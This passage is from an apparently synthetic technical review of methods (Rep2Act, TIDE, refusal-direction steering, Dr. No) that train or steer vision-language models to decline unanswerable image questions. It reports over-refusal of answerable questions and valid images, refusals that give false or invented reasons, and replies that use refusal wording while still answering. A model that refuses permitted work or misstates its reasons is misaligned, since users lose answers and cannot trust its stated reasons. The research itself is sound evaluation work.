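| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% (2.4%) | 94.9% (17.7%) | 94.2% (22.3%) | 88.7% (24.1%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

Training raised refusal much more than instructions did, but it often taught the model to use refusal language while still answering, which gives the user an unsupported claim. The effect of DPO also varied greatly between models, adding less than 5 points in InternVL3-8B and 54 in Qwen.

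### Choosing to answer or decline first

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, is meant to prevent this kind of contradiction. They had found that Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model answers both (see the section on real photographs). Rep2Act makes the model first output a letter, "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable, then its reasoning, then its reply.

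Besides ordinary training on example replies, the method uses three penalties. One trains a small classifier to predict the right letter from the hidden states of the later layers, at the end of the prompt. Another makes the model itself favour the right letter clearly:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (score of the right letter − score of the wrong letter))

For example, with invented numbers, if "U" is the right letter and scores 3.0 while "A" scores 2.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 1. The last penalty keeps the rest of the reply consistent with the letter. The researchers run the same correct reasoning and answer through the model twice, once after the right letter and once after the wrong one, and penalise the model unless the text is clearly more probable after the right letter.

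In use, the trained model combines the classifier's probability with its own probability for each letter, picks a letter, and writes the rest of the reply to follow it.

Rep2Act raised action accuracy on the test set of VAD-R, He and Chen's benchmark, from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Action accuracy is the share of questions on which the model correctly chooses to answer or decline, whether or not its answer is right. Always answering would score 50%. When asked directly whether each question could be answered, the untrained models scored 74.7% and 83.4%, about 12 and 5 points below Rep2Act. Rep2Act also produces the judgment and the reply together, without a separate yes-or-no question.

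Without the last two penalties, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.00%. Adding either one raised the score to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.33%. Used alone, the penalty on the letter scores made replies contradict the letter more often, lowering consistency from 95.67% to 89.00%. With both penalties, consistency was 99.33%.

The gains were much smaller on benchmarks that He and Chen did not train on. The 3-billion-parameter model's action accuracy rose from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen emphasise that, under TUBench's own prompts, the model beat GPT-4o, a much older commercial model, on F1 (53.3% against 52.2%), but GPT-4o had the higher accuracy (66.7% against 64.9%). On TUBench's general visual questions, Rep2Act lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.4% to 68.2%. The model has therefore learned to recognise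 the kinds of missing evidence in VAD-R much better than missing evidence in general.

### Training with the wrong image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* addresses blank and mismatched images with a method called TIDE. The researchers define a "mirage" as any reply that treats such an image as if it contained the evidence needed to answer the question. This definition is broader than answering when no image is given.

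They trace the problem to the standard training objective. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question's wording mostly gives the answer away, this difference is small and training has little reason to prefer the model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never determines how the model should respond to them.

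TIDE has two stages. The first trains only the projection layer to match each question with its own image rather than with four wrong ones:

loss = −log( exp(*s*₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ / 0.2) )

Here *s*₀ is the similarity between the question and its own image, and the sum runs over all five candidates. If the right image scores 0.5 and the others 0.1, the loss is about 0.43. If all five score the same, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61.

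The second stage trains the model on each of 3,000 questions four times: with the question's own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

The researchers applied this recipe to ten models, repeating some with different random seeds, which gave 15 trained models. The mirage rate fell in every one, from a range of 45.0% to 88.2% before training to a range of 2.9% to 18.1% after. After training, mirages were most common on wrong images from the same domain. Averaged over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from other domains, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on images from the same domain. A language model identified the mirages using a caption of the image.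 In a validation sample, human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its mirage labels, so the rates are probably too high both before and after training.

Further experiments show which training examples matter. The table gives results on a separate development set for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with different versions of the second stage alone.

| Training examples | Mirage, black image | Mirage, same domain | Mirage, other domain | Valid images declined |
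|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid, black and random wrong images | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |

Training a model to decline one kind of unsupported question teaches it to decline only some of the others. Training on valid images and wrong images from the same domain cut mirages on images from other domains to 5.0%, but the model still produced them for 62.4% of black images. A model trained to decline only on black images produced mirages for more than 90% of wrong images, and one trained to decline unanswerable questions about valid images did so for about 70%. Random wrong images worked as well as carefully chosen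 ones.

Training on valid images alone made mirages almost universal, which supports He and Chen's suggestion that training models to answer causes the problem. Part of this effect may come from learning to give short replies, which leave less room to mention that the image is wrong. Telling the untrained model to answer directly also raised its overall mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

The evidence for the first stage is weaker. By itself, it raised Qwen's mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, the second stage alone cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 7.3%, nearly as low as the 5.2% reached with both stages. The researchers also prove that a contrast between images rules out models that ignore the image, but their proof applies to a different contrast, based on answer probabilities. Training a model with that version left mirages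 near their original rate.

### Pushing the hidden states towards refusal

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. For the refusal direction described in the opening section, Suresh and colleagues matched the refused and answered questions by category. They used separate validation questions to choose one layer and one steering strength per model, and kept these settings throughout.

With no instruction, the push raised refusal by 8.0 points in InternVL3-2B, 4.4 in InternVL3-8B and 5.2 in Qwen. These effects are much smaller than those of instructions or training, but they transferred across prompts, with refusal rising by 1.1 to 15.1 points for every model under all seven prompt conditions. All but one of the 21 increases were statistically distinguishable from zero.

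The researchers also steered the models equally hard in a random direction and in a direction computed after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each category. The real direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusal than either. An arbitrary disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect, though the researchers tested only one random and one shuffled-label direction per model, under two of the seven conditions.

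Dr. No, a method from Hasanov and colleagues, uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of a single average direction. To find the features, the researchers wrote 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions came with the wrong image, asked about an absent object, contained a false premise or lacked the correct option. They kept the unanswerable questions that LLaVA-1.6 correctly declined and the answerable ones it answered correctly, then looked for features much more active in one group than in the other.

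The method then changes the hidden states of the prompt at one layer:

new state = old state + *g* · *α* · (abstention directions − commitment directions)

The abstention directions belong to the three features most associated with declining, and the commitment directions belong to the three most associated with answering. The strength *α* is fixed for each benchmark. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the abstention features become more active on the current question, so the method steers more strongly when the model already shows some sign of declining.

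The table shows results before and after steering. For MM-UPD, the fourth column counts the pairs in which the model handled both the answerable and the unanswerable question correctly. The last column gives the best result from methods that reject low-confidence answers.

| Test | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: correct | Both correct | Both correct, best confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
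| UNK-VQA | 33.2 → 50.3% | 37.5 → 31.5% | – | – |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 32.3 → 40.9% | 81.1 → 80.4% | 24.6 → 30.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-UPD, options do not fit the question | 65.3 → 77.4% | 78.8 → 77.9% | 37.2 → 45.5% | 49.4% |
| MM-UPD, question does not fit the image | 78.1 → 84.6% | 76.3 → 75.1% | 53.4 → 57.6% | 54.9% |

Steering helped on all four tests, but it beat the best confidence method on only one of the three parts of MM-UPD. Hasanov and colleagues state that steering improved on an instruction to abstain across all three parts, but in their figures the instruction alone did better when the correct option was missing (37.7%) and when the options did not fit the question (50.5%). On UNK-VQA, steering with an ordinary direction in the hidden states did almost as well as steering with sparse features, with a harmonic mean of the two accuracies of 38.2% compared with 38.7%.

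This method has difficulty with questions whose correct option is missing, because the image and the question don't conflict. Suppose an image shows a woman in overalls, and the model must choose whether she is wearing a dress, a skirt or a swimsuit. The model can identify the overalls, but it must then detect that "overalls" is not an option. Confidence methods have an advantage here, because a model that favours "overalls" may give none of the options a high probability.

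The researchers' selection of examples may add to the problem. They included questions with the correct option removed, but discarded those the model answered anyway. If LLaVA-1.6 seldom declined such questions, few of them would have influenced which features the method uses.

### The cost of over-refusal

A method that makes a model decline more often is useful only if the model still answers the questions it can answer. Instructions can fail badly on this count. In the UNK-VQA results described earlier, LLaVA-1.6 lost most of its correct answers when it was instructed to abstain.

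Suresh and colleagues found no sign of this problem after training or steering, but their tests were easy. The trained models refused none of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and the steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image or list its objects. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, did not change detectably. A model could pass these tests while refusing every specific question about a photograph. A harder test would pair each MoHoBench question with a similar one that can be answered from the same image.

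He and Chen's test is closer to that. Before training, both of their models answered every answerable VAD-R question. After Rep2Act training, the 3-billion model declined 20 of 150 (13.3%), and the 7-billion model's results work out to 18 of 150. Scores on three ordinary benchmarks fell by no more than 0.64 points, so the training seems to hurt performance mainly on questions about small or partly hidden details, where it is hard to decide whether the image shows enough. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the trained 3-billion model's sensitivity is about 2.2, compared with 1.4 when the researchers asked the untrained model for a judgment. Rep2Act therefore made the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as more willing to decline.

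How often TIDE-trained models wrongly decline on valid images varies widely between training runs. Across four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the seeds with the fewest mirages declined most often. The lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, came from a seed of InternVL3-8B that declined on 44.3% of valid images and whose accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Another seed of the same model had a mirage rate of 13.5% but declined on only 6.2% of valid images.

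Developers can adjust the balance between wrongful declines and mirages after training. For one seed of Qwen, lowering the score of the word that begins a refusal cut wrongful declines from 29.2% to 10.0% and left the mirage rate at 10.3%. Much of the difference between seeds therefore comes from their different thresholds for declining.

The researchers also compared TIDE with a filter based on SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text. On the development questions, the filter and one TIDE-trained Qwen model both had a 6.0% mirage rate, and the filter wrongly declined slightly less often (25.8% against 29.2%). But the TIDE-trained model gave more correct answers (45.4% against 38.4%), because a filter can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. On the main test, TIDE usually had fewer mirages than the filter at the same rate of wrongful declines.

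### Whether the stated reason is correct

Suresh and colleagues classified the reason given in each refusal. Even under the safety instruction, at most 22 of the 900 replies gave a safety reason, so the models usually did not copy the reason the prompt suggested. When the evidence instruction or the general instruction turned an answer into a refusal, 65.7% to 84.1% of the new refusals cited the evidence. For steering, the share was 42.6% to 81.6%.

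These labels record only the type of reason a model gives. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen refused 854 questions and gave an evidence-based reason every time, but it could have been repeating a learned phrase.

He and Chen use a stricter measure that counts a refusal as correct only if it identifies what is missing. One comparison method predicts whether a question is answerable, then makes the untrained model complete a sentence that begins "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With the 3-billion-parameter model, this method chose correctly between answering and declining 81.33% of the time, but only 26.00% of its full replies were correct. Without the method, 30.00% of the untrained model's full replies were correct. Forcing a model to give a reason can therefore make it fabricate something new about the image. Rep2Act trains models on explanations of the missing evidence,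 and He and Chen report that it improved the accuracy of full replies as well.

TIDE trains models to decline with fixed sentences, one for blank images and another saying that the image does not show what the question asks about. Using a single sentence for all cases worked equally well, so the wording is weak evidence of what the model detected. When a TIDE-trained model gives the second sentence for a valid image, the stated reason is false. Dr. No's tests can't assess reasons because the model replies with only a letter.

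### Whether the original model uses the same signal

A method can work by strengthening a process the model already uses, by connecting unused information to the answer, or by creating a new ability. Better refusals alone don't show which of these happened.

Rep2Act probably depends heavily on information already present in the untrained model. A simple classifier using the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's first-word scores predicted answerability with 87.33% accuracy, close to the trained model's 88.33%. Yet the untrained model declined only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions, so it made little use of that information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Rep2Act's decisions were equally accurate without the hidden-state classifier, so their accuracy does not depend on reading the answerability signal directly. That classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.918 but only 63.33% accuracy, because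 its threshold was badly placed.

TIDE gives less insight into the original model because it may have taught the models a comparison similar to the SigLIP filter's. That filter is a separate network that detects many mismatches without using the vision-language model's internal signals. The benefit of TIDE extends beyond the exact training images. When the researchers left one of the ten domains out of the second stage, the mirage rate on that domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained with both stages on all ten. But TIDE made no measurable difference on HallusionBench, the test of visual illusions mentioned earlier, so what the models learned helps them recognise when they have the wrong image but not when they have misread the right one.

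Steering is closer to a causal test because it uses signals found in the unmodified model. But Suresh and colleagues derived their direction by comparing unanswerable questions that a model refused with ones that it answered, so the direction could represent a general readiness to refuse and carry no information about the image. Hasanov and colleagues' features are also tied to how the model behaved, though their gate shows that some are active before any intervention.

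Removing the direction or the features would be more informative than strengthening them. If the model then answered questions it normally declines, it must have been relying on them. Researchers could also compare Suresh and colleagues' refusal direction with He and Chen's answerability direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both studies used. If steering along the answerability direction changed refusals only when the image lacked the answer, that would be much better evidence that the model can decline because of what is in the image.
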